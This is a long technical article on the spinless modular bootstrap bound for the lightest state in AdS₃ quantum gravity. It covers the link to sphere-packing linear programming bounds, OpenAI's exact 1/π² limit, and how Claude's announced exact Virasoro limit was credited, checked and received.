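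The functional is positive on the vacuum for c between 1 and 4 and for c above 12, so Δ₁ is less than (c + 4)/8 in both ranges. Above 12, positivity is proved for sufficiently large c and supported by numerical evaluation of the integrals for smaller c. Between 4 and 12, the functional is negative on the vacuum and gives no bound.

At c = 4 and c = 12 the vacuum's value is exactly zero, and the formula gives spinless bounds of 1 and 2. These are the best possible, because the spinless equation has a solution with each gap. The solution at c = 12 has primaries at Δ = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with 196,882 of them at Δ = 2. That number is the monster theory's 196,884 minus two descendants of the vacuum, one right-moving and one left-moving. The monster theory has the same partition function, but all of its excitations move around the ring in one direction, which has the whole central charge of 24.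 No theory with a central charge of 12 in each direction can have a gap of 2, because numerical bounds that include spin are strictly lower.

### From c/8 to c/8.503

When c is large, the functional's value on the vacuum is well above zero, which leaves room to improve the bound. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* therefore added a multiple of a second functional from the line problem, one that is negative on the vacuum.

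To see which gaps the combination excludes, consider a primary with Δ = μc. At large c, the sign of a functional's value on this primary depends on the integrand near a single value of z. The condition that determines it can be written as

μ = 1/12 + (1 − 2z) K(z)² / (6π²)

Here K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which equals π/2 at z = 0 and increases with z. A primary at the black-hole threshold, μ = 1/12, has z = 1/2, and one at μ = 1/8 has z = 0. The vacuum, at μ = 0, has z ≈ 0.8876.

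The original functional has the sign of 2z − 1. It is positive on the vacuum but negative on every primary between c/12 and c/8, so it cannot exclude a gap in that range. The combination has the sign of

(2z − 1)(a − z)(a + z − 1)

where a is a number between 0 and 1/2 that depends on how much of the second functional one adds. This expression is positive when z is less than a, and again when z is between 1/2 and 1 − a. Increasing a makes the functional positive on more primaries below c/8, which improves the bound. But the vacuum's z must not exceed 1 − a, so a can be at most 1 − 0.8876, or 0.1124. Putting z = 0.1124 into the formula for μ gives 0.1176, which is 1/8.503.

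The argument resembles Hellerman's, but it reflects the vacuum's z about 1/2, whereas Hellerman's reflects the vacuum's energy about zero. This leads to a lower scaling dimension. The proof determines only the part of the bound that grows in proportion to c and leaves a constant unspecified, so c/8.503 gives the limiting slope, not a bound at any particular c.

### The limits in one universe

A universe with a radius of 800G has c = 1200, and its lightest black holes are near Δ = 100. The successive results give these numbers:

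| Result | Value at c = 1200 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| c/6 + 0.4737, Hellerman | 200.5 | strict bound |
| (c + 4)/8, *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* | 150.5 | strict bound |
| c/8.503, *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* | 141.1 | proved, but only as a limiting slope |
| full fitted formula, Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues | 134.4 | estimate of the best spinless bound at this c |
| c/9.08, Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues | 132.2 | limiting slope, extrapolated |

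The integral functional lowers the strict bound from about twice the mass of the lightest black hole to about one and a half times that mass. A theory with a gap of 145 at c = 1200 would contradict the numerical estimate of 134.4 but not the proven bound of c/8.503, because that bound includes an unspecified constant that could make up the difference. The numerical estimate is probably accurate, since the same formula gives 200.6 at c = 1800, where the strict computer bound is 201.0.

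The last two rows differ by about 2 because the fitted formula contains a logarithm. The logarithm becomes negligible compared with c only slowly, so the limiting slope is hard to read from data even at c above 1000.

### Where the question stood in 2026

Neither slope improved over the next seven years. In October 2026, Perlmutter still listed both 2019 results as the best known, and reached c/12 only by adding an assumption about the statistics of high-energy states.

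A proof of the exact spinless limit needed either the best functional at large c or a way to avoid using it. The integral functional is the best one only at c = 4 and c = 12. The line problem supplies infinitely many others. The proof of c/8.503 combines two of them, but nobody knew which combination was optimal. In 2020, *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* considered generalising an older sphere-packing bound that comes close to the best limit for theories of clock-hand fields. This might produce new techniques, but the paper did not expect an exact solution "without some new idea".

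Exact answers were rare even in the simpler line problem. Herček and Levine (2026), in *Existence of extremal solutions in the 1d conformal bootstrap*, point out that every exact optimal functional known there belongs to a free theory, in which particles do not interact. For interacting solutions, physicists had only numerical approximations. It was not obvious that a best solution had to exist, since solutions might approach the best value without reaching it. Herček and Levine proved that one does exist in a large class of line problems, those that fix the gap and maximise the strength of one interaction.

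The question of the best slope dates from Hellerman's 2009 paper, so it was seventeen years old when Claude solved it in November 2026. "Decades-old" is a loose description of this problem, though a fair one of research on quantum gravity in AdS₃, which goes back at least to Brown and Henneaux in 1986.

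## The link with packing spheres in high dimensions

For theories of c clock-hand fields, the spinless bootstrap is equivalent to a method mathematicians already used to put an upper bound on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of 2c dimensions. An AI model at OpenAI found the exact high-dimensional limit of that method three and a half months before Anthropic announced Claude's result. Theories with only Virasoro symmetry lead to a related but different problem, so its result does not apply to them.

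### How densely can spheres fill space?

The density of a packing is the fraction of space that lies inside the spheres. In two dimensions the spheres are circles. A square grid of touching circles covers 78.5% of the plane, and a triangular grid, in which each circle touches six others, covers 90.7%, the highest density possible. In three dimensions the highest density is about 74%, which is how tightly grocers stack oranges. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing is denser, and Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, as Murtagh recounts in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* (2026).

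In high dimensions, even the densest sphere packing fills only a tiny fraction of space, and nobody knows what that fraction is. If a packing has no room for another sphere, doubling every radius covers all of space. Doubling the radius multiplies a sphere's volume by 2^d in d dimensions, so the original density was at least 2^(−d). Later work has improved this bound only slightly. The best lower bound cited in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (Vanoni, Guo and Torquato, 2026) is Bo'az Klartag's, which is larger by a factor proportional to d². Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved in 1978 that the density is at most about 2^(−0.599d). In 100 dimensions, 2^(−d) and 2^(−0.599d) differ by a factor of about a trillion.

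### The linear programming bound

Cohn and Elkies (2001), in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, developed a way to prove an upper limit on density from a single function. Take spheres of diameter 1, so that no two centres are closer than 1. Then look for a function f on d-dimensional space with two properties:

- f(x) is zero or negative whenever x is at least 1 away from the origin.
- The Fourier transform f̂ is never negative, and f̂(0) is positive.

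The Fourier transform splits a function into waves, and f̂(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Every function with these properties proves that

density ≤ (volume of one sphere) × f(0)/f̂(0)

The proof is short when the centres form a lattice, meaning a regular grid, with one centre for every volume V. A standard theorem, the Poisson summation formula, equates two sums:

Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(k)

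The left side adds up f over all the centres, and the right side adds up f̂ over the waves that have the same phase at every centre. Only the centre at the origin can add a positive amount to the left side, so the left side is at most f(0). No term on the right is negative, so the right side is at least f̂(0)/V. The number of spheres per unit volume, 1/V, is therefore at most f(0)/f̂(0). OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* gives the version for irregular packings, which adds up f over all pairs of centres and leads to the same limit.

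In one dimension the spheres are rods of length 1 on a line. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| when |x| ≤ 1 and zero otherwise. Its Fourier transform is the square of sin(πk)/(πk), which is never negative, and f(0) and f̂(0) both equal 1. The density is therefore at most 1, which rods laid end to end achieve. In most dimensions nobody knows the best function. The bound is named after linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear conditions, because finding the best function is an infinite version of that problem.

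### From clock-hand fields to spheres

In a theory of c clock-hand fields, each primary has c right-moving momenta and c left-moving ones. In *Maximizing the spectral gap for free bosonic CFTs*, Chu and Jung (2026) treat these 2c numbers as the coordinates of a point. The primaries then form a lattice with one point per unit volume, and Δ is half the squared distance from the origin. The gap is half the squared distance between nearest neighbours, so a theory with a large gap gives a dense packing.

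With one field, the lattice is a rectangular grid with spacings 1/r and r. The best choice is r = 1, which gives the square grid and a packing density of 78.5%. The triangular grid is denser, and it gives the list, with a gap of 0.577, that no spinless functional can rule out.

*Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* showed that the resemblance extends to the proofs. The spinless equation for c clock-hand fields requires

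t^(c/2) Σ e^(−2πtΔ)

to stay the same when t becomes 1/t, where the sum now includes the vacuum at Δ = 0. If Δ = r²/2, each primary contributes e^(−πtr²), a Gaussian function of the distance r. In d dimensions, the Fourier transform of this Gaussian is t^(−d/2) e^(−πr²/t). When d = 2c, the power of t is exactly the one in the bootstrap equation, which becomes

Σ G(r) = Σ Ĝ(r)

for every Gaussian G. This is the Poisson summation formula with V = 1 and the same distances on both sides.

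A functional combines this equation at many values of t, merging many Gaussians into one function h. The functional's value on a primary at distance r is g(r) = ĥ(r) − h(r). A second Fourier transform turns ĥ back into h, so the transform of g is −g. Proving that the gap is at most R²/2 requires a g that is not zero everywhere and is nonnegative both at the origin, which represents the vacuum, and at every distance of R or more.

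Any function f that satisfies the conditions of Cohn and Elkies produces such a g. One stretches or shrinks f into a function h for which h and ĥ are equal at the origin, so g is zero there. Beyond some distance R, h is zero or negative while ĥ is zero or positive, so g cannot be negative. The stretching that makes the two values equal also fixes R:

R^d = f(0)/f̂(0)

The density limit is therefore the volume of a sphere of diameter R, and the gap limit is R²/2. Improving one improves the other.

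The reverse step is harder because g fixes only the difference between ĥ and h, while a packing function needs each to have the right sign. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* therefore matches the bootstrap to the part of the packing method that changes sign under the Fourier transform. The paper also stresses that this correspondence links two methods of proving limits and does not turn every packing into a CFT. OpenAI's later proof shows that the limiting slope is the same for both methods.

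### Turning densities into gaps

A sphere of diameter √(2Δ₁) in 2c dimensions has volume (πΔ₁/2)^c / c!, which is the density that corresponds to a gap of Δ₁. For the triangular grid, with c = 1 and Δ₁ = 0.577, it gives 0.907, as it should. When c is large, c! is roughly (c/e)^c, and the formula becomes

density ≈ (πeΔ₁/2c)^c

Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's 1978 limit on packing density, 2^(−0.599d), becomes 2^(−1.198c) in d = 2c dimensions. Taking the c-th root gives πeΔ₁/(2c) ≈ 0.436, so the gap is at most about c/9.797. They used a different method, but Henry Cohn and Yufei Zhao proved in 2014 that the linear programming bound is always at least as strong, so the best spinless functional has a slope no greater than 1/9.797.

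A density of 2^(−d) gives πeΔ₁/(2c) = 1/4, so the gap is c/(2πe), or about c/17.08. A typical theory of many clock-hand fields has the same gap, so its sphere packing is about as dense as the simple doubling argument guarantees. Klartag's extra factor doesn't change the slope, because the c-th root of d² approaches 1.

### Eight and twenty-four dimensions

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska found a function that limits the packing density in eight dimensions to that of a known lattice, E₈, which proved that no packing is denser. She and four colleagues soon did the same for the Leech lattice in twenty-four dimensions. Mathematicians using AI tools have since written both proofs in a form that a computer can check completely, as EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes.

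Nearest neighbours in E₈ are √2 apart, so the largest spinless gap at c = 4 is 1. A theory equivalent to eight free fermions has this gap. Nearest neighbours in the Leech lattice are 2 apart, which gives a gap of 2 at c = 12. The right-moving theory that preceded the monster theory has this gap. Its 24 states of dimension 1 do not lower the gap, because they are descendants of the vacuum under the larger symmetry. Chu and Jung use the symmetries of the Leech lattice to prove that no theory with twelve ordinary clock-hand fields has a gap of 2, as numerical spinning bounds had already indicated.

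These solutions give little information about large c. The ratios of the gap to c are 1/4 and 1/6, and a straight line through the two points has a slope of 1/8, well above the true limit. Similar lattices do not seem to exist in higher dimensions either. If a packing reached the linear programming bound, the solution of the bootstrap equation would determine how many neighbours each sphere touches on average. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* calculated this number for every dimension up to 250. The number was too large to be possible in every dimension except 1, 2, 8, 24, 180, 181 and 192, and there was no sign of an exact solution in the last three.

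### The guess of π²

Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Henry Cohn, Thomas Hartman, David de Laat and Amirhossein Tajdini estimated the limit at large c in the same 2020 study. They adapted the fast algorithm that three of them had built for Virasoro symmetry, and again extrapolated to infinite order before taking c to infinity.

The result was a density limit of about 2^(−0.6044d), equivalent to a gap of about c/9.869. They also guessed that the exact denominator is π² (about 9.8696), but they called that conjecture "much more speculative" and had no derivation, even a rough one.

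When there are many computed levels, about the lowest 2/π of them, or 64%, follow a straight line, and the rest curve away from it. The straight part matches the energies of free fermions in the one-dimensional problem that supplied the exact functionals. The study found no explanation for why the change happens at 2/π.

An exponent of 0.6044 is only slightly better than 0.599. The difference lowers the density limit by an extra factor of two about every 187 dimensions. But nobody had improved the exponent since 1978, and it was not clear that the linear programming bound could.

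### OpenAI's exact limit

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* proved the guess correct. The proof came from Astra, a model that was unreleased at the time. It shows that as d grows, the d-th root of the best density limit from linear programming approaches √(e/2π), or about 0.658. This gives the exponent 0.6044, which improves on the 1978 result. No choice of function can do better, so improving the exponent further would need a different method.

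In terms of g, the theorem is that the smallest possible R approaches √d/π. Since d = 2c and the gap is R²/2, the best spinless bound for c clock-hand fields approaches

Δ₁ = c/π² ≈ c/9.87

To see why R cannot be smaller, start with the integral of g over all of space, which equals ĝ(0) = −g(0) = 0. The positive and negative parts of g therefore balance, so the negative part makes up exactly half of the integral of |g|. All of the negative part lies within distance R of the origin. But the proof shows that the region within any radius a fixed percentage below √d/π contributes only an exponentially small fraction of that integral, so R cannot be that small.

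The model first tried to prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and similar general estimates. According to OpenAI's notes on the proof, these showed only that R is at least about √d/(2√π), which would allow a slope as low as 1/(4π), or about 1/12.57. Such estimates measure the overall size of g but don't account for where g is negative.

The successful argument uses the Mellin transform, which breaks a function into waves in the logarithm of distance. It turns the Fourier transform into a reflection multiplied by a known factor. The Mellin transform of g extends to a strip of complex frequencies. The integral of |g| bounds the transform on one edge of the strip, and the reflection then gives a bound on the other edge. A standard theorem combines these into a bound at every point in between. Near the first edge, this bound shrinks exponentially with d when R/√d is less than 1/π.

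The other half of the proof constructs functions that come arbitrarily close to the limit. It begins with a Gaussian, which is its own Fourier transform but has most of its weight in a shell at the wrong radius, about 0.399√d. Changing its Mellin transform moves the critical radius to √d/π, about 0.318√d. The ideal change would destroy the function's rapid decay at large distances, so the construction uses slightly weaker changes that approach the ideal one.

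The model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) found no confirmed error in the reviews it examined. Salmon (2026), in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π*, soon proved a counterpart for error-correcting codes with a similar argument about where a function's weight can lie. Not all of the physics literature reflects the result yet, and in October 2026 Perlmutter still gave c/9.797 as the best bound for clock-hand theories.

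The slope 1/π² is the limit of the method, and real theories may have much smaller gaps. Vanoni and colleagues show that some sets of distances between sphere centres pass both sign tests at densities with the exponent 0.6044, but nobody knows whether any packing has those distances. The densest packings proved to exist correspond to a gap of c/17.08. The difference already appears at c = 3, where Chu and Jung prove that no theory of three clock-hand fields has a gap above 3/4, while the numerical bootstrap only rules out gaps above 0.8227, even with spin included.

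### What carries over to Virasoro symmetry

With Virasoro symmetry alone, the bootstrap still looks for a function that equals minus its own Fourier transform and is never negative beyond some distance. The function now lives in two dimensions, however large c is, because the Virasoro equation has √t in place of t^(c/2). A primary with scaling dimension Δ has a distance r given by r²/2 = Δ − (c−1)/12. Primaries above the black-hole threshold therefore behave like points in a plane, but the vacuum has Δ = 0, which makes r² negative and its distance imaginary.

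| | c clock-hand fields | Virasoro symmetry only |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the matching space | 2c | 2 |
| Vacuum's r² | 0 | −(c − 1)/6 |
| Best spinless bound at c = 4 and c = 12 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Slope extrapolated from computer results | 1/9.869 | 1/9.08 |
| Best proved slope in October 2026 | 1/π², exact | 1/8.503 |

OpenAI's proof depends on features that change in the Virasoro problem. It requires the dimension to go to infinity and g to be zero at the origin, which makes half of the integral of |g| come from the negative part of g. In the Virasoro problem, the origin represents a primary exactly at the threshold, where g can be positive. The condition on the vacuum instead involves values of g at imaginary distances, including extra terms for the vacuum's missing descendants, so the positive and negative parts of g need not balance.

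The slope 1/π² does not apply to Virasoro theories either, because a CFT without the larger symmetry doesn't have to obey the clock-hand bound. Density limits for spheres therefore cannot settle the Virasoro question. A Virasoro bound would not limit the density of spheres, because a theory of clock-hand fields always has a Virasoro primary with Δ = 1. At large c, such a theory satisfies any Virasoro bound, and its gap under the larger symmetry can be anything the clock-hand bound allows.

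The algorithm works for both problems, and for clock-hand fields its extrapolated slope agrees with the exact value to about one part in ten thousand. This makes the Virasoro estimate of 1/9.08 more credible, although that estimate is less certain because its fit includes a logarithm.

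## What Claude proved about the limit

Anthropic announced on 17 November 2026 that Claude had "found the exact limit of the simplest version" of the modular bootstrap, meaning the strongest bound that version can give. The announcement's summary gives no formula or number for the limit. The technical details are in a later part of the announcement and in a preprint on the repository Hexagon.

The "simplest version" is most likely the spinless bootstrap with Virasoro symmetry alone. Physicists also call the version for clock-hand fields "spinless", as *Bootstrapping Euclidean Lattices* (2026) does when it relates the bootstrap to sphere packing in 2c dimensions. But OpenAI's theorem of August 2026 had already fixed the limiting slope for that version, which left the Virasoro case open.

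### What makes a limit exact

An upper bound on the gap is exact if no functional can lower it. The usual proof combines a functional that excludes every larger gap with a list of scaling dimensions and counts that satisfies the bootstrap equation and has a gap equal to the bound. No functional can exclude a list that satisfies the equation, so none can lower the bound.

The functional's contributions from the matching list add up to zero and none of them is negative, so the functional must be zero on the vacuum and at every level of the list. Each half therefore constrains the other, because the list can only contain levels where the functional is zero.

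*Cutting corners* (2026) uses this connection to find an exact bound in a related problem about how sharp corners affect quantities such as entanglement entropy. The calculation starts from a guess at the best solution, then builds the required zeros into a formula for the functional, which reduces the remaining conditions to a set of linear equations. The functional also proves that no other solution reaches the bound.

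### Both halves at c = 12

At c = 12, where the largest spinless gap is 2, one can check both halves with a calculator and some nineteenth-century mathematics. The matching list has the same numbers of states as the monster theory. One of the conditions on it is the first-derivative condition at β = 2π, which requires the sum of N(E) E e^(−2πE) over all states, including descendants, to be zero:

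| Energy E | Δ | Number of states | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −535.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 196,884 | 367.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 21,493,760 | 149.91 |
| 3 | 4 | 864,299,970 | 16.89 |
| 4 | 5 | 20,245,856,256 | 0.98 |
| 5 and above | 6 and above | | 0.04 |

The positive contributions add up to 535.49 and cancel the vacuum's contribution. The list also satisfies the infinitely many other conditions, so no spinless functional can exclude a gap of 2.

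For the other half, suppose that some list has a gap of 2 or more. The integral functional behind the bound (c + 4)/8 is zero on the vacuum and at Δ = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and positive at every other Δ above 2. Its values on the list must add up to zero, so every primary in the list has a whole-number Δ. The vacuum energy is −1, so all the energies are whole numbers as well. Z is therefore a series in whole powers of e^(−β), and adding 2πi to β does not change it. This symmetry and the one that exchanges β and 4π²/β determine Z up to an added constant, by a classical theorem. The constant is the number of states at Δ = 1, which is zero here, so only one list is possible, and its gap is exactly 2.

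No theory with a central charge of 12 in each direction has this spectrum, because no assignment of spins to its states works. The spinless equation doesn't require such an assignment, so the spectrum still determines the limit of the spinless method.

### A solution for every large universe

No similarly neat list is available for general c, but a cruder one takes only a few lines to construct. Let a = (c − 1)/12, the threshold for primaries, and let λ = Δ − a be a primary's height above it. The vacuum's term in the reduced equation is

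V(t) = √t e^(2πta) (1 − e^(−2πt))²

This term changes when t becomes 1/t, but the sum V(t) + V(1/t) stays the same because its two parts swap. The sum is therefore a solution if V(1/t) equals the contribution of some collection of primaries with no negative counts.

To check this, define the series

B(u) = 1 + u + u²/4 + u³/36 + …

in which the k-th power of u is divided by (k!)². Integrating term by term shows that V(1/t) is exactly the contribution of primaries spread continuously over all λ above zero, with density

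2π [ B(4π²aλ) − 2B(4π²(a − 1)λ) + B(4π²(a − 2)λ) ]

The k-th term of this density is proportional to a^k − 2(a − 1)^k + (a − 2)^k, which is never negative when a is at least 2, because x^k is convex for positive x. The construction therefore works for every c ≥ 25, and the solution has a vacuum and no other primary below (c − 1)/12.

At c = 25 the threshold is Δ = 2, and the solution has about 3.4 million primaries spread between Δ = 2 and Δ = 3. The integral functional excludes gaps of 3.625 or more, so the best spinless bound at c = 25 lies between 2 and 3.625.

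A CFT with a discrete list of energies can't have a continuous spread of primaries, but the functional method allows one because a functional that is nonnegative at every Δ also has a nonnegative total over the spread. The solution therefore gives the same lower bound of 1/12 on the limiting slope as the shifted clock-hand list, but unlike that list, it has a vacuum.

### Raising the gap above the threshold

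The continuous solution has many primaries just above the threshold. To show that the limiting slope is larger than 1/12, one would have to remove them and repair the equation using only heavier primaries.

The removed primaries contribute very little to the partition function. At t = 1, the square torus, primaries at height λ contribute roughly

e^(−2π(√a − √λ)²)

times as much as the vacuum. At c = 1200, the threshold is near Δ = 100. Deleting every primary below Δ = 132 would change the partition function by less than one part in 10⁵⁰ at any temperature. An approximate calculation at large c would not notice the difference, but the bootstrap equation has to hold exactly.

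Deleting a primary at height λ′ breaks the symmetry. Subtracting the mirror image of its contribution as well restores the symmetry, but it disturbs the counts all the way down to the threshold, including the range that was supposed to be empty. The mirror image is a continuous spread with density 2πB(−4π²λ′λ), and the series B oscillates between positive and negative values when its argument is negative. For a primary with λ′ = 32, which is near Δ = 132 at c = 1200, the spread starts right at the threshold and first changes sign at λ ≈ 0.001.

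A successful repair must make many changes at once so that their mirror images cancel everywhere below the new gap and no count above it becomes negative. There are enough heavier primaries to absorb large changes. Numerical work from 2019 suggests that such repairs are possible up to a gap of about c/9.08, above which a functional rules them out.

Numerical near-solutions can't replace exact solutions in this half of the argument. For c just above 1, Benjamin and colleagues searched for spectra with a gap, using only primaries with Δ up to 6. Below about c = 1.02, the search found near-solutions with gaps larger than the team's rigorous upper bounds allow. The bounds also take into account primaries above Δ = 6, which the search left out.

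A functional made of finitely many derivatives can act on the partition function one state at a time. One made of an integral or infinitely many derivatives may give a different answer when it acts on each state separately than when it acts on the whole sum, in which case the proof by contradiction fails. Herček and Levine call functionals that avoid this problem "swappable", and their sum rules hold only for those.

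### An exact slope without an exact functional

Proving an exact limiting slope requires less than proving an exact bound at each c. The proof must show that functionals exclude the gaps corresponding to any slope slightly above the limit once c is large enough, and that no functional does this for any slope slightly below it. Neither part requires a perfect functional or a perfect list at any particular c.

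The exact results on sphere packing and codes from 2026 have this form. For codes, Salmon used a sequence of increasingly elaborate functions, based on a hierarchy by Gay, Jeronimo and Liu. The first level of the hierarchy had already improved the best known limits on codes, and deeper levels get arbitrarily close to the exact value.

The second half can also be proved without an explicit list. OpenAI's sphere-packing proof uses an inequality about where a function's weight can lie to directly rule out functions that would do better. Vanoni and colleagues later constructed sets of distances that match the limit. For sphere packing, a general theorem called strong duality guarantees that the best upper bound from functions equals the best density from sets of distances. The constructed sets only have to match the exponential rate, so no single set has to be the best possible.

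### Where the constant can lie

For Virasoro symmetry, the continuous solution and the proved bound of c/8.503 put the exact slope between 1/12 (0.0833) and 1/8.503 (0.1176). The numerical extrapolations fall in the upper half of this range.

The data for clock-hand fields were precise enough to suggest π², but estimates of the Virasoro denominator varied between 9.01 and 9.08 depending on the fitting formula. Many simple expressions lie in that range, so no one could identify the exact constant from the numbers alone.

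## How the result was found, checked and received

Anthropic announced the bootstrap result together with one on the Hawking-Page transition, in which a hot gas in a theoretical universe suddenly turns into a black hole. Claude completed a calculation that physicists had set up in 2003 and found that the change stays sudden even where spacetime no longer has a definite shape. Some press reports describe Claude's methods and checks only for the Hawking-Page problem, so those details may not apply to the bootstrap.

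### From preprint to announcement

The bootstrap preprint probably arrived on Hexagon around 7 November 2026. Its number is consecutive with that of the Hawking-Page preprint, which is dated 7 November according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026). An unrelated work numbered about fifty places later appeared on 10 November.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes both as faster and cheaper than their predecessors and better at coding and cybersecurity. By 11 November, Anthropic had publicly credited Fable 5.2 with the Hawking-Page calculation. The post explaining both results followed on 17 November.

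### Which model did the work?

Anthropic's post credits Fable 5.2 with both results. But as EconoTimes points out, the Hawking-Page preprint identifies the system only as an internal Claude research model, without a version. These may be the same model, since Fable 5.2 was internal until two days after the preprint's date. Anthropic may also have used a research version that differs from the one it released.

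This affects whether physicists can expect similar help from the model they can buy, but not whether the bootstrap limit is correct, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. An earlier case shows why it is useful to know what help to expect. In August 2026, the physics writer Matthew von Hippel listed some unsolved problems from his former research field on his blog. Anthropic staff read the list and used the company's Claude Science platform to solve one of them, a long calculation in particle physics. Von Hippel's *It Got to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000, at least 90% of which paid for running the language model rather than the calculation itself.

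Von Hippel wrote about that work for Anthropic's science blog, and the company paid for von Hippel's time. Von Hippel had not seen the model's logs but found the company's account believable, partly because Anthropic had not used an internal model, so other scientists would soon try similar problems with the same tools and expose any exaggeration. Another research group had obtained most of the result at about the same time, with much less help from AI.

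The first of these safeguards applies to the bootstrap result only if the released Fable 5.2 is the model that produced it. Even then, a repeat attempt would be hard to interpret. Boero reports that Anthropic limited some capabilities of the released models, so the model might fail because of those limits, though they may not affect its work in physics. A success would mean little unless the model had no access to the published answer.

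### How Claude worked

*Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026) describes how Claude worked on the Hawking-Page problem, but not how it worked on the bootstrap. For the Hawking-Page problem, Claude ran "a small research group of copies of itself", worked out almost every piece of the calculation independently, and compared its mathematics with known results.

The two problems required different kinds of work. Physicists had known since 2003 which calculation would settle the Hawking-Page question, but its size stopped them. It required evaluating thousands of mathematical terms and controlling the infinities that appear along the way (Elia, 2026, *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*). Von Hippel's problem was similar, with a clear recipe that researchers had refined over several papers. In von Hippel's view, good scientific AI systems could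 already follow such recipes consistently, so the success was not very surprising.

Nobody had a comparable method to follow for the exact bootstrap limit, so the bootstrap result is better evidence that Claude can find a new argument. The Hawking-Page result mainly shows that it can carry out a very long calculation correctly.

### Checking a number and checking a limit

According to EconoTimes, a physicist checked the Hawking-Page calculation in several known cases, and another Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method. The result is the coefficient −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures the strength of the interactions. Its sign is negative, which means there is one sudden transition rather than the two gradual ones a positive sign would have meant. Two different methods are unlikely to give exactly the same number if one contains a mistake, so their agreement is good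 evidence that the result is correct.

Neither check covers the bootstrap result. A second calculation would be less useful for this result because the exact limit is a claim about every possible functional, which no finite set of calculations can confirm.

Earlier results can expose some mistakes in any formula for the best spinless Virasoro bound at every c. The formula would have to reproduce the exact answers at c = 4 and c = 12. At c = 1800, it would have to give a value between the black-hole threshold, about 150, and the strict computer bound, about 201.

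A limiting slope can be compared closely only with the 2019 extrapolations, which used values of c from 300 to 700. Over that range, changing the slope from 1/9.08 to 1/9.01 raises the growth of the bound by 0.34, while the logarithm in the best fit contributes 0.37. A slightly steeper line can therefore reproduce most of the logarithm's effect, and only the logarithm's slight curvature distinguishes the two.

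A slope far from these two values would be a reason to look for an error in the proof or in the extrapolation, but a slope between them would be only weak evidence that both are right. The comparison would be a much stronger test if the proof also gave the next term, such as the exact coefficient of the logarithm. With both the slope and that coefficient fixed, there would be little freedom left to adjust the fit, so a mistake would be easier to detect.

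### What a computer-checked proof could settle

Mathematicians can use Lean to verify AI-generated proofs, but the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that "there is nothing like that for physics". He expects repeated false alarms until physicists find other ways to identify sound work.

The bootstrap limit avoids much of this difficulty. Perlmutter calls the modular bootstrap "a paragon of well-definedness" because it is fundamentally a mathematical problem. One can state the spinless equation, the conditions on a functional and the definition of the gap without mentioning gravity. OpenAI's exact limit for clock-hand fields solves a closely related problem and already has a Lean proof, so the Virasoro limit should be suitable for one too. Lean could not verify the step from CFTs to black holes, which depends on the conjectured AdS/CFT correspondence.

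A person would also have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the intended one. Small changes to the question give different answers, each with a valid proof:

| Question | Limiting slope |
|---|---|
| Virasoro symmetry, with the number of derivatives fixed before c grows | 1/6 |
| c clock-hand fields, with t^(c/2) in the equation instead of √t | 1/π² |
| Virasoro symmetry, with the best functional chosen separately at each c | between 1/12 and 1/8.503 by earlier proofs |

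Lean would accept a correct proof of either of the first two answers, but neither answer is the best spinless bound for theories with only Virasoro symmetry. The first answer differs from the third only in the order of two limits, which is easy to overlook in a formal statement. A reader can check these details without following the rest of the proof.

### Publication and response

Hexagon, which hosts the preprints, is a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It does not peer-review submissions. Software screens each one, and a human moderator also looks at it during the site's test phase, but acceptance is not a judgment that the work is correct or new.

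Entries on Hexagon can carry labels describing how people contributed. An entry from 10 November is labelled "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". Labels about human understanding are useful for AI-generated mathematics because a computer can confirm a proof before any person understands why it works. Hexagon has a category for mathematical physics but none for high-energy theory, the usual category for papers on the modular bootstrap. Specialists who follow only high-energy theory listings on other sites would not come across the preprint on Hexagon.

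On 21 November, Elia wrote that neither preprint had yet received a full independent review. Elia considered the results a significant step in the use of AI for fundamental research, but stressed that they concern idealised models rather than the black holes that astronomers observe.

Oppenheim's criticism concerns another paper, which appeared on 25 November. In it, Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who had worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, claimed to have a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to such a theory and check the paper against them. They listed 21 and found that the paper solved one minor one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim knew the subject well enough to conclude that the paper had not established its claims, but had not checked every detail of the agents' work.

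Oppenheim also proposes three quick tests for any new theory of quantum gravity. The theory should produce the right black-hole entropy by counting states, have the full symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. These tests don't apply to Claude's bootstrap result because it is not a theory of gravity. Any error in the result would have to be in the mathematics or the choice of equation.

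## What the limit says about quantum gravity

In gravitational terms, the exact spinless limit is the largest mass the lightest object in an AdS₃ universe can have before a method that uses only energies rules the theory out. If Claude's result covers theories with only Virasoro symmetry, as seems likely, it fixes the slope of that limit at large c. Earlier proofs had placed the slope between 1/12 and 1/8.503. A construction from September 2026 shows that the slope cannot be 1/12, so the limit stays above the black-hole threshold at large c.

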